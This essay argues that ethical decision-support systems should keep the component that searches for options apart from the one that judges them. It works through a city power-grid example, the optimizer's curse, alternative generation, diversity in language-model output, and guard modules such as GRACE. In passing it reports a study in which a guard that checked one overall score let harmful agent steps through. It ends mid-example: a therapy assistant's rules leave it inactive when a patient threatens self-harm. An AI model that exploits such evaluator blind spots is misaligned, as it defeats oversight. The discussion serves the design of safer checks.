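# Separating optimisation from independent evaluation in ethical decision-support systems

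## Why the part that finds options should not be the part that judges them

Ethical decision-support software helps people choose among courses of action when the choice has to meet ethical requirements as well as practical ones. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, gives examples that range from planning a journey by sustainable transport to hiring, decisions about mental health patients and public policy. Such software can recommend, by listing options with arguments for some of them, or critique, by checking a person's proposed option against a store of ethical norms. Kennedy's conceptual design gives both jobs to one software assistant, so an error in the assistant's store of knowledge may well affect both its recommendations and its critiques. The jobs can instead be given to different components, in the hope that the one that judges an option will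 detect errors made by the one that found it.

### A city and its power grid

Suppose a city has money for batteries and solar equipment and 20 possible sites for them on its power grid. This setting comes from *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing whether automated systems behave ethically. A plan states which sites get equipment and how much each may support the local voltage. The choice of sites alone allows just over a million plans. For each plan, a simulation of the grid measures the total cost, the evenness of the voltage across the network, the service to rural and under-served areas, and the network's ability to keep voltages safe when demand shifts or a line fails. Improving one of these can worsen another. A cheap plan may leave disadvantaged neighbourhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*,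 an account of the same work, opens with this concern.

Each plan is an *option*. Cost and reliability are *objectives*, measurable quantities that the city wants to lower or raise. "Protect the under-served districts first" is a *value criterion*, a stated ethical requirement or priority. The *optimiser*, also called the generator, searches for plans and proposes those that score well on its objective. The *evaluator* judges the proposed plans against the objectives and value criteria but does not search for plans. The evaluator may be a set of calculations, a language model, a panel of residents or some mix. The *decision-maker*, in this case the city council, chooses a plan and is accountable for that choice.

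| Role | May see | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Grid model, prices, objectives, fixed limits | Propose plans and score them | Approve a plan |
| Evaluator | The proposed plans, the facts about the grid and its users, the objectives and value criteria | Rate plans, reject them, report what it cannot judge | Search for plans or rewrite them |
| Decision-maker | The plans, the scores and the ratings | Set the objectives and value criteria, choose a plan or none | Leave the choice to the software |

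Some existing designs separate the decision-maker from the optimiser but have no separate evaluator. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes simulations for military command in which people design the ethical measures beforehand, the simulation explores the options, and a human commander chooses from a few of them. The simulation applies those same measures while it explores, so a plan that does well because a measure is faulty will reach the commander with a good ethical score.

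### An optimal plan is not yet a justified one

Optimisation finds the decision that does best on an objective within a set of constraints. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that it is a mistake to treat the optimal plan as the right one, even though it looks proven, because people have to make value judgements before the search can start.

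The objective is the clearest example. Somebody has to decide what counts as doing well and choose a number to stand for it. Laufer and colleagues describe a risk score that health services applied to 200 million Americans a year to decide who should get extra care. Its designers trained it to predict future health costs, not health needs. Black patients had historically received less access to care, so the score recommended too few of them. The city could make the same error by measuring the harm of an outage in lost electricity sales, which would give very little weight to a district of small flats where people buy little power.

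Ethical constraints exclude any plan that breaks them, but they don't rank the plans that remain, so a search for profit or savings tends to produce a plan that only just meets them. A developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will usually find that the most profitable tower contains exactly that number. Similarly, if the city minimises cost subject to serving 30 per cent of the under-served load, it should expect to serve about 30 per cent. It may serve much more if it instead maximises that service within a budget, even though both models include cost and service. In public transport, Laufer and colleagues likewise compare private operators that maximise profit under access rules with a public agency that maximises access within a budget.

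The optimiser is also limited to the options it is given, in this case 20 sites that somebody picked. Insulating homes or replacing the worst lines in a poor district might serve the city's values better than any battery, but a search over those 20 sites cannot find either option. This narrowing is common. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) observes that decision-support methods typically evaluate one strategy, or a small number fixed in advance.

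The decision-maker often cannot see these choices. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2022) describes operational research, the discipline that builds mathematical models for decisions, as a relation between a client who asks for advice and an analyst who gives it. The analyst makes technical choices whose effects the client usually cannot check. One such choice is to add up separate scores, which assumes that the things being scored can be traded for each other. A council that accepts a weighted sum of cost and service therefore accepts, perhaps without meaning to, that a large enough saving can make up for any loss of service to the poorest district.

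Laufer and colleagues point out that changing "minimise" to "maximise" makes the worst plan optimal. With a narrow enough set of alternatives and a suitable objective, any decision solves some optimisation problem, even a decision that somebody had already made. "Optimal" therefore means that a plan best solves the problem people wrote down. An evaluator that only recomputes the optimiser's objective cannot check whether that was the right problem.

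Adding values that the optimiser's objective leaves out is often worthwhile, because it directs the search towards better options. A separate judgement is still needed, because searching distorts scores, including ethical ones.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the optimiser compares 100 plans and, for simplicity, that each is truly worth 50 points. Its scores are right on average, but each contains a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 40 and 60. The optimiser puts forward the plan with the highest score. Because the plans are equally good, this is the one with the largest positive error.

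*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws as 5.015 standard deviations. The distribution is symmetrical, so the largest of 100 errors lies on average half that distance, about 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10, this is about 25 points, so the winning plan appears to be worth about 75.

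Choosing the option with the highest score tends to overestimate its value, even when nobody has cheated and no individual score was biased upwards before the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They proved that a person who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, and they suspected that this helps explain why experienced managers distrust analysts' figures. The general term for the overestimate is *selection bias*. It arises because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, an instance of Jensen's inequality, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) uses to explain the same bias in randomised experiments. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias for decisions fitted to data and connects it with overfitting, the tendency of a statistical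 model to perform better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

A second scorer now rates the winning plan. Its errors have the same spread as the optimiser's, and the *error correlation* between the two is 0.6. Error correlation measures how closely two components' errors move together, from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If both errors are normally distributed, the expected value of one, given the other, is the correlation times the other. The optimiser's error on the winner averages 25 points, so the second scorer's averages 0.6 × 25 = 15 points, and it rates the plan at about 65. A scorer whose errors are independent of the optimiser's rates the plan at its true score of 50 on average.

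The gap matters when someone acts on the score. Suppose the council funds only plans that score 60 or more, and none of the 100 plans deserves that score. The optimiser's own score for the winning plan will almost always reach 60. The scorer with correlation 0.6 will pass the plan nearly three times in four, and the independent scorer about one time in six. The correlated check therefore helps, but much less than an independent one would.

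In general, write σ for the standard deviation of the optimiser's errors, m(N) for the average maximum of N standard normal draws, ρ for the error correlation and σₑ for the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors. For N options of equal worth:

- the optimiser overestimates the winner by σ × m(N);
- the evaluator overestimates it by ρ × σₑ × m(N).

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the optimiser's formula as one of a handful of laws for systems of fallible judges. The factor m(N) grows slowly, from 0.85 for three options to 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and just under five for a million unrelated options. It would be lower for the city's million plans, because plans that share most of their sites also share most of their errors, and an error common to every option does not affect which one wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement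 Loops*, model this by splitting each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own, which alone can lift it above the rest.

Real plans differ in worth, and this softens the effect. Let the true worth of the plans also follow a normal distribution, with mean 50 and standard deviation τ. The winner now wins partly on merit. The share of the variance in scores that reflects true worth is the *reliability*, λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²), and the optimiser's overestimate shrinks to σ × √(1 − λ) × m(N), as Arbuzov also derives. The evaluator's shrinks by the same factor, to ρ × σₑ × √(1 − λ) × m(N). For 100 plans and errors of 10 points on both sides:

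| Spread of true worth (τ) | Optimiser's score for the winner | Rating with error correlation 0.6 | Average independent rating, equal to the true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| 5 | 78 | 69 | 56 |
| 10 | 85 | 78 | 68 |

Even when the plans differ as much as the errors do, the winner is some 18 points worse than it looks. This disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than people once thought. Smith and Winkler's original paper simulated three options with equally spaced true values, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the results after a reader pointed out a fault in the simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, although the analyst then picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

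This effect has not been measured in a complete ethical decision-support system. The nearest measurements come from language models. Hu and Tang let models rewrite their own instructions, scored the rewrites on a small set of test questions, and kept a rewrite if it scored better. They then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than this held-out accuracy when 16 questions were used for selection, and 1 to 5 points higher when 256 were used. Those gaps built up over repeated rounds, so they don't cleanly test the effect of a single choice among many options. For single rounds, the noise model accurately predicted how much of a winner's apparent lead would remain on other questions, with an average error of 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

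#### Does the overestimate matter, and could arithmetic remove it?

A statistician may object that the optimizer's curse makes the estimate of what a decision will bring too optimistic, but the decision may still be the best one available, as Gelman (2026) argues in *The optimizer's curse*. *Valuing Winners* also separates picking the winner from estimating its value, and notes that somebody who only needs to pick can use the raw estimates. This is right for a city that has to choose one of these plans rather than none, and whose scores are all equally noisy.

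Neither condition is safe to assume. A council can usually do nothing or spend the money on something else, so it needs to know a plan's value as well as its ranking. Value criteria often set a minimum, such as a level of service that no district may fall below, and an inflated score can make a plan appear to meet the minimum when it does not.

Unequal noise does more damage because it also distorts which option is chosen. Laufer and colleagues describe how investors applied Harry Markowitz's method for optimising a portfolio and found that the assets with the highest expected returns also had the largest measurement errors. The "optimal" portfolios did worse than holding equal amounts of everything. On the grid, suppose that 50 of the plans serve districts with good metering and have errors of 5 points, while the other 50 depend on districts with few meters and have errors of 15. All are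 still truly worth 50. The highest-scoring plan in the well-metered half will score about 61, and the highest-scoring one in the other half about 84. The optimiser will nearly always propose a plan for the districts with the least data. If the under-served districts are also the badly metered ones, which is at least plausible, the plans that most need ethical review are also the most likely to have inflated scores.

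Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulling harder where the estimate is noisy. This correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism", needs no second judge and works on average. When Hu and Tang shrank their winners' measured leads by an estimate of reliability, the average came within 0.6 points of the held-out figure; without shrinking, it was 5 points off with 16 questions. The city should make this correction whatever else it does.

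Shrinkage cannot identify which plan the optimiser has scored wrongly. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged. It also depends on knowing how large the errors are, which usually requires measuring the same options again by other means. Finally, shrinkage applies only to quantities the optimiser scores, so it cannot help if the optimiser has no measure of who loses power in a heatwave.

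Adding ethical values to the optimiser's objective is not enough on its own, because the search then favours plans whose fairness it overestimates, just as it favours plans whose savings it overestimates. Suppose the score is the sum of a cost part and a fairness part, with unrelated, equally large errors that still come to 10 points in total. On average, half of the winning plan's 25-point excess is then in the fairness part, so its fairness score is 12 or 13 points too high.

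### Independence is a property of errors

Here, an evaluator counts as independent of the optimiser if its errors are no more likely on the options the optimiser misjudges than on others. This does not depend on who built or runs the evaluator. If two firms under separate contracts build an optimiser and an evaluator that read the same outdated list of under-served districts, both components will overrate the same plans. One office might run both components and still achieve low error correlation if they work from different measurements.

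Agreement between the optimiser and the evaluator is a poor guide to whether they are independent, because two good judges will often agree by both being right. In the last row of the table above, the scores of an optimiser and a fully independent evaluator correlate at 0.5 across the 100 plans because some plans really are better than others. With an error correlation of 0.6, the scores correlate at 0.8. The scores alone don't show whether agreement comes from shared insight or shared mistakes, so measuring error correlation requires some plans whose true worth is known.

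Adding evaluators of the same kind does not help much either. If twelve of them each have an error correlation of 0.6 with the optimiser, their average rating for the winning plan is still about 65. Averaging removes the noise peculiar to each evaluator but leaves the errors they share with the optimiser. It also reduces the scatter, so the panel's wrong answer looks more certain than a single evaluator's would. According to Arbuzov, when the biases of k judges correlate with each other at ρ, the panel removes as much bias as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 therefore remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges.

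The evaluator may not search either, because choosing the plan it rates highest tends to select one it has overrated. Suppose the optimiser passes on ten plans, all truly worth 50, and the evaluator's errors are independent of the optimiser's. The evaluator's rating of any one plan is right on average. But if the system recommends whichever plan the evaluator rates highest, that plan's rating will average about 65, even though the evaluator's errors are independent of the optimiser's. A council that picks from a shortlist in this way needs a fresh rating of the chosen plan from somebody whose score played no part in the choice.

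Accounting has a much older version of this arrangement, called *separation of duties*. The employee who approves a payment does not also record it and reconcile the bank statement, and a large cheque needs two signatures. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets out the rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). For information technology, GAO asks managers to consider dividing responsibilities so that no one person controls all the critical stages of a process. This can mean separating the people who design a new system from those who test it and those who put it into service. Separating the optimiser from the evaluator closely resembles separating the designer from the tester.

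The accounting rule of dividing duties was designed mainly to prevent fraud and individual mistakes. A second person helps because they do not profit from the theft and probably will not make the same mistake. Selection bias can occur without dishonesty, and the second component may well make the same mistake as the first, especially if it learned from the same data. Dividing the duties therefore allows errors to differ but does not ensure that they do. For example, two clerks who check a payment against the same forged invoice will both approve it.

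The evaluator needs to share the decision-maker's aims. Having errors unrelated to the optimiser's is not enough, since an evaluator that rated plans by the colour of the battery casings would meet that condition and still be useless. The evaluator also needs the facts, including which districts lose power most often, who lives there and what the equipment can do. It should not share the optimiser's errors, but this is hard to avoid when both use the same data, because data tend to contain errors. If both components read the same demand forecast, a mistake in the forecast affects both, however different the two programs are.

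To avoid sharing the optimiser's errors, the evaluator can get the same facts from a different source, such as outage records or a field survey instead of the forecast the optimiser uses. This source may be somewhat less accurate and still provide a better check on the winning plan. In the earlier example of 100 plans of equal worth, an evaluator with errors of 10 points and a 0.6 correlation with the optimiser's errors is more accurate over a random selection of plans than one with errors of 15 points and no correlation. But on the winning plan, which the council is about to pay for, the first evaluator's typical error is about 17 points, compared with 15 for the second.

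## Generating a range of options to be judged

An evaluator can rate only the plans it receives, however independent its errors are, so it cannot approve a good plan that nobody proposed. Suppose the optimiser sends the evaluator the city's five cheapest plans, and none of them gives the eastern district any backup power. Whether the evaluator rejects all five or approves the least bad of them, the eastern district gets no backup power. The optimiser has determined this outcome by leaving plans out, even if the evaluator rated all five correctly.

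This *bias by omission* does not require intent. When an optimiser ranks a million plans by cost, the top of the list usually consists of near-copies, because swapping one site for its neighbour barely changes the cost. *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) describes an earlier approach to wastewater planning that tended to produce too many plans, most of them much alike. Lengthening the list therefore adds little, so the optimiser has to search deliberately for plans that differ.

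### Trading a little cost for different plans

One method for generating options comes from public works. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that models built to find "the answer" are often not very useful to planners, partly because they leave out important parts of the problem. Brill proposed using them to generate alternatives instead, a technique that became known as *modelling to generate alternatives*. It relies on an observation by Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that many plans can score almost equally well yet differ drastically in what would be built. Some of those plans may be much better on issues that the model omits.

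*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy problem in which a model maximises one quantity, x, and omits a second, y, that people also care about. The optimal plan has x = 100 and y = 1. Another plan has x = 99 and y = 100, so giving up 1 per cent of x improves y a hundredfold. The numbers are artificial, but an analyst who looks only at the optimum cannot tell whether a real problem has a similar trade-off.

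Brill's version of the method, called Hop, Skip and Jump, works as follows when the objective is cost:

1. Find the cheapest plan that meets all the constraints. Call its cost c\*.
2. Choose an acceptable extra cost, a, and add a constraint that no plan may cost more than c\* + a.
3. Under these constraints, minimise the sum of the decision variables that were above zero in any plan found so far. A decision variable might be the capacity built at a site, so this pushes the search towards sites that earlier plans did not use.
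4. Repeat step 3, counting each new plan among the earlier ones, until the search finds nothing new or there are enough plans.

Chang and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical regional sewage system with 15 sources of waste and 12 possible treatment sites. The cheapest design cost $1.917 million a year and had six treatment works. With a 5 per cent allowance, the method found four distinct designs, with six to nine works each. With 10 per cent it found only three, but the second differed from the first in 23 of a possible 24 locations of works and sewers. Raising the allowance to 20 per cent changed little. A wider allowance can therefore produce larger differences between designs, up to a point, without producing more designs.

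### Three plans for the grid

Here is the method applied to the city's grid, with invented figures. The optimiser minimises cost, and every plan must serve at least 30 per cent of the under-served load. Plan A is the cheapest, at $10 million. The council accepts up to 5 per cent more, so the limit is $10.5 million. The optimiser then finds plan B, which uses the fewest of A's sites of any plan within that limit. If two plans tie, it takes the cheaper one. Next it finds plan C, which uses the fewest sites from either A or B. The search stops there because all 20 sites have appeared in at least one plan.

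| Plan | Sites used | Cost ($ million) | Under-served load served | Cooling centres with backup power, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–8 | 10.0 | 30% | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 9–14 | 10.4 | 38% | 2 |
| C | 1, 2, 15–20 | 10.5 | 36% | 5 |

The evaluator has data for the last column that the optimiser lacks, because it has the health department's list of buildings that open to the public in a heatwave. If the evaluator received only plan A, it could report that heatwave protection was poor, but the council would not know whether anything better was affordable. With all three plans, the council learns that another half a million dollars would protect four more cooling centres.

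Sites 1 and 2 appear in every plan. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) suggests checking a set of alternatives for such "must-haves", and for "must-avoids" that no near-optimal plan includes. Three plans are too few to prove that a site is essential. To test site 1, the city can exclude it and search again. If no plan then costs less than $10.5 million, site 1 is a must-have.

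The decision-maker should set the allowance, because it determines how much the city might pay for things the model leaves out. In energy research, *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) uses 5 per cent and *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses 10 per cent. Selection bias is a reason not to make the allowance too small. Plan A's true cost is probably more than $10 million, so a limit of $10.5 million may exclude plans with accurate estimates that would actually cost no more than A.

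### What a Pareto set leaves out

An option belongs to the *Pareto set* if no available option improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. If the city computed this set for cost and service, it would discard plan C, because plan B costs less and serves more of the under-served load. The evaluator would never see plan C, even though it offers by far the best heatwave protection. Brill warned that when a model omits something important, the best plan may be among those that rank as inferior in the model.

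There are also practical difficulties. Chang and colleagues point out that some objectives are hard to quantify, that the full set of plans may be impractical to compute when there are many objectives, and that many of the plans in it hardly differ.

A Pareto set shows trade-offs that a cost limit hides. A $12 million plan that serves 60 per cent of the under-served load could belong to the set, but a 5 per cent cost allowance excludes it. Viens and colleagues suggest Pareto methods for concerns that people know about before the search and can model, and generating alternatives for concerns they can't, such as how a regulator would rank the plans. The city has both kinds. Adding cooling centres as a third objective would stop plan B from dominating plan C, but the model would still omit some other issue. Planners can also combine the methods. *G-ORACLE* (2026), on energy planning, cites work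 that explores designs close to the Pareto set, and a study by Sasse and Trutnevyte that used near-optimal plans to show trade-offs between cost and regional equity.

Modelling to generate alternatives can produce plans that use different sites but affect people in much the same way. For example, batteries at two neighbouring sites may protect the same streets. Chang and colleagues tried two measures of how much plans differ, the number of facilities that differ and the total difference in capacity, but noted that neither captures how far apart the locations are. For an ethical review, it would make more sense to compare the share of each district's load that each plan protects.

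Hop, Skip and Jump may also miss a moderate plan that most districts could accept. According to *ORACLE* (2025), these searches usually have two goals, to find maximally different plans and to avoid a bias for or against particular combinations. Hop, Skip and Jump pursues only the first directly. *Revealing design archetypes* similarly argues that many such methods produce a handful of alternatives and may omit important ones. Its own method maps the boundary of the whole near-optimal space and then generates large numbers of plans within seconds. Somebody still has to pick the few that a council can read, and can leave out a good plan in doing so.

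Rerunning the optimiser with different prices is not a reliable way to generate a range of options. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* explains that each resulting plan is optimal for its own assumptions but may not be near-optimal under the original ones, and that the plans together may not represent the range available.

### Asking a language model for options

A language model could suggest measures that a search over the 20 sites cannot find, such as home insulation. Its plan might be unaffordable or cause unsafe voltages, so the plan still has to go through the simulation.

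*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can devise good ethical options. Its evidence concerns short written dilemmas, not complete decision-support systems. The researchers assembled 307 dilemmas, about half from film plots and half from situations that an AI system might face, each with two conflicting options. To each they added a *compromise*, which preserves an aim from each side through a definite trade-off, and a *reframed* option, which changes the problem, for instance by adding a new principle or stakeholder. People wrote these additions for 164 dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered the results.

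Thirteen models also wrote their own additions for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on. Raters then compared people's options in pairs with those of three models on 100 instances. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons that each source won.

| Source | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Reframed: overall | Reframed: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
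| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |

The models clearly did better than people overall, but on the feasibility of reframed options, GPT-5 did about as well as people and Qwen did worse, so the most appealing proposal may not be the most practical. Nobody carried out any of the options. The human baseline is also fairly weak for the city's purposes, because the writers were graduate students or graduates who aimed to cover at least 15 dilemmas in a two-hour session, in 20 to 30 words per option. A resident who knows the eastern district might do much better.

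In a second part of the study, which matters more for pairing an optimiser with an evaluator, five people and 15 models each chose one of the four options in every dilemma. People chose an added option 60.4 per cent of the time when a person had written it and 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. The models' average rose from 41.0 per cent for options written by a person to 82.0 per cent for those written by GPT-5. GPT-5's preference for its own options cannot explain this rise, because the average for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also rose, from 34.5 to 75.1 per cent.

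Choi and colleagues caution that people and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the gap may partly reflect the dilemmas themselves. But the human judges saw the same dilemmas and showed almost no gap, so it seems unlikely that GPT-5's options were that much better. If the city uses language models both to propose and to judge options, it should expect them to undervalue what residents write. Rewriting every option in the same format may help if the models are responding to style, which the study does not establish.

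### How alike the proposals are

A hundred plans from a language model may contain only a few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models and found that a single model tends to repeat itself on open-ended requests and different models often give similar answers.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists aligned, with 1 as the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, because pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. They also objected that nobody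 had measured how alike people's answers were.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar answers are within one model, between models and between people, using 23 open-weight models and 390 requests in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. On this measure, using different models closes about half of the gap between one model and a group of people. Only about three people answered each request, but the gap between one model and people also appeared when the researchers compared overlapping strings of characters instead.

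Models also produced less varied solutions than people in tasks closer to planning. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people's solutions to a problem had an average similarity of 0.382, compared with 0.562 to 0.678 for a model's, depending on the prompt. *DivAlgo* (2026) measured the share of distinct approaches to programming problems that a set of solutions covered. Where the approaches differed only in how they organised the data, human-written solutions covered 79.6 per cent of them and the models' solutions covered 23.3 per cent. None of these studies used plans for a public decision, so the size of the effect on such plans is unknown.

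Prompting does not reliably make a model's ideas more varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a model creative personas raised the number of categories its ideas covered from about 19 to 23. But in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, random personas raised the similarity between solutions from 0.596 to 0.678 when the model produced several at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request made the answers measurably more varied but did not clearly increase the number of ideas. The city should therefore use several models and count how many plans differ in what they build and whom they serve, rather than rely on a similarity score.

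### Checks on the option set

The options should include the status quo. The evaluator should judge "build nothing" by the same criteria as the other options, counting the outages the city expects if it does nothing. Without that baseline, a council may choose the best of three plans that all leave some district worse off than it is today.

**One option should come from outside the system.** A residents' group or an engineer from another utility could draft it before seeing the shortlist and without being limited to the 20 sites. The city's engineers can then supply the missing costs and technical details, so the evaluator does not reject the idea for being unfinished. A language model playing a resident is a poor substitute. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models imitating the study's writers produced metaphors that were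 less varied than those of any human group, and came close to human variety only by becoming less fluent.

For each stage, the record should give the number of plans removed and the rule that removed them, such as "cost above $10.5 million" or "shares seven sites with plan A". If a person removed a plan by hand, the record should give that person's name and reason. The city can then send the evaluator a random sample of the discarded plans. If 5 per cent of the discarded plans are better than everything on the shortlist, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. The highest-rated plan in the sample, like any plan chosen for its high rating, needs a fresh rating before anyone changes the removal rules.

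## Where the ethical evaluation enters the search

Once the city has an optimiser that can produce different plans, it has to decide when the evaluator acts. The evaluator could set limits before the search starts, rate the plans when it ends, check the one plan about to take effect, or criticise drafts along the way. These arrangements differ in the information they pass between the two components. Sending more information from the evaluator to the optimiser can improve the plans, but it also gives the optimiser more chances to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

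| Arrangement | What the optimiser receives | What the evaluator examines | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted kinds of action, fixed before the search | A list of what it may do | The situation, before any plan exists | People can state the requirement in advance and would not trade it away |
| Ratings of finished options | Nothing | The whole shortlist | Values conflict, the options are few and there is time to deliberate |
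| A final check that can block | A pass or a refusal | The one plan or action about to take effect | Decisions are fast or frequent, violations are clear and a safe fallback exists |
| A revision loop | Criticisms of each draft | Every draft | Critics can identify faults reliably and the optimiser can repair them |

The council might permit only plans that serve at least 30 per cent of the under-served load. The optimiser can then skip plans that the council would refuse. But it applies the rule to its own estimates, so the search favours plans whose service it overestimates. Suppose that 20 cheap plans each truly serve 28 per cent, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each plan has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to reach 30 per cent, and there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. If one of these is the cheapest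 plan that appears to qualify, the optimiser will propose it. An evaluator that estimates the plan's service from outage records, with errors of the same size but unrelated to the optimiser's, has only a 16 per cent chance of passing it. The plan therefore needs a second check with other data, even when the optimiser has already applied the rule.

Rating finished options keeps the verdicts away from the optimiser, so the search cannot adapt to them. This suits the council's main decision, where a handful of plans differ in cost, fairness and heatwave protection and people have weeks to discuss them. However, the evaluator cannot improve a plan, so if it rejects the whole shortlist, somebody has to order another search.

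A final check suits the software that will later run the batteries better. The software may decide every few minutes whether to discharge them, which is too often for a council to deliberate, and the check can block it from draining a battery that a cooling centre needs. The designers have to choose what happens after an action is blocked, because a battery that does nothing during an outage can also harm people. They should also avoid checking a single overall score, since a gain in one place can hide a violation in another. *SiLR* (2026) tested this on language-model agents that operate tools. A check on one overall score let through 43 of 120 harmful steps, while a check with separate conditions for each branch of the system let through none.

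In a revision loop, the evaluator might return plan B with the comment that four of the six cooling centres still have no backup power, and the optimiser would search again. This can produce a plan that no single search would have found. It also reveals the evaluator's criteria to the optimiser, and repeating the loop many times can gradually reduce the evaluator's independence.

### Ethical layers in robots

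Robotics researchers have already designed separate ethical components. Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, designed for autonomous weapons, suppresses, restricts or changes a lethal action so that it stays within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Alan Winfield and colleagues later proposed a *consequence engine*, which simulates the likely outcome of each action a robot could take and filters the actions by safety and ethical rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) reviews this work and notes that such designs judge single actions or short plans. A series of acceptable decisions can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, a council that funds one plan a year could put the eastern district last every time without any plan breaking a rule. The evaluator therefore needs a record of earlier decisions.

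Arkin's team built the governor as a separate module, but its judgements depended on information from outside it. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of early systems, the team assumed a weapon could identify targets accurately in war, and the team's case studies supplied the identifications in advance. The case studies therefore tested the governor's reasoning but not the perception it relied on.

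### GRACE, step by step

A recent design in this tradition is GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose it as an answer to what they call the *flattening problem*. Most AI agents have a single policy, a function that turns the agent's internal state into an action. If one policy has to cover both what is useful and what is permissible, four difficulties follow:

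- people cannot see the grounds for a decision, especially when the policy is a neural network;
- ethical limits that exist only implicitly in the policy tend to fail in new situations;
- people affected by a decision have no particular part of the system to challenge;
- testers have to check the whole policy, because they cannot examine the ethical part alone.

If a neural network trained on cost and fairness together recommended plan B for the grid, residents of the eastern district could not tell whether the network gave their heatwave risk little weight or had no data on it. Each case would call for a different remedy.

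GRACE divides the policy among three modules and adds an adviser outside the system:

- The *moral module* works out which kinds of action are permissible, by applying explicit rules to the facts.
- The *decision-making module* contains the original AI agent. It picks the specific action that best serves the agent's task within those limits.
- The *guard* checks whether this action belongs to a permitted kind. If not, it blocks the action and can ask for another.
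- The *moral advisor* is a person, a committee or some other authority that reviews what the system did and corrects the rules.

A kind of action, such as "protect the patient's location", covers many specific sequences of steps. Jahn and colleagues separate the two levels because ethical reasons usually concern kinds of action, while software carries out particular ones, such as dialling a number.

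Let o be what the system observes at a given moment. Leaving out the memory that each module keeps, three equations link the modules:

1. Φ = MoralModule(o)
2. a′ = DecisionModule(Φ, o)
3. a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

Φ is the set of permitted kinds of action, a′ is the proposed action and a is the action that the system takes. In GRACE, the decision-making module corresponds to the optimiser. The moral module and the guard share the evaluator's role. The moral module sets limits before the choice, and the guard can block the proposed action afterwards, so GRACE combines two of the four arrangements.

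The same Φ appears in the second and third equations, so the guard can catch an optimiser that breaks the rules but cannot detect that the rules are wrong. All three modules also receive the same observation, so if it is false, they may all act on it.

#### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. Its moral module starts with two rules, written in a form that the philosopher John Horty developed to represent reasons that stronger reasons can defeat. The first rule is to protect private information. The second, which outranks the first, is to follow any wish the patient expresses.

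A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The system responds as follows:

1. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private. It has no rule about harm, so protecting the location is the only kind of action it permits.
2. The decision-making module cannot send help without disclosing the location, so it does nothing.
3. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses nothing, and lets this pass.
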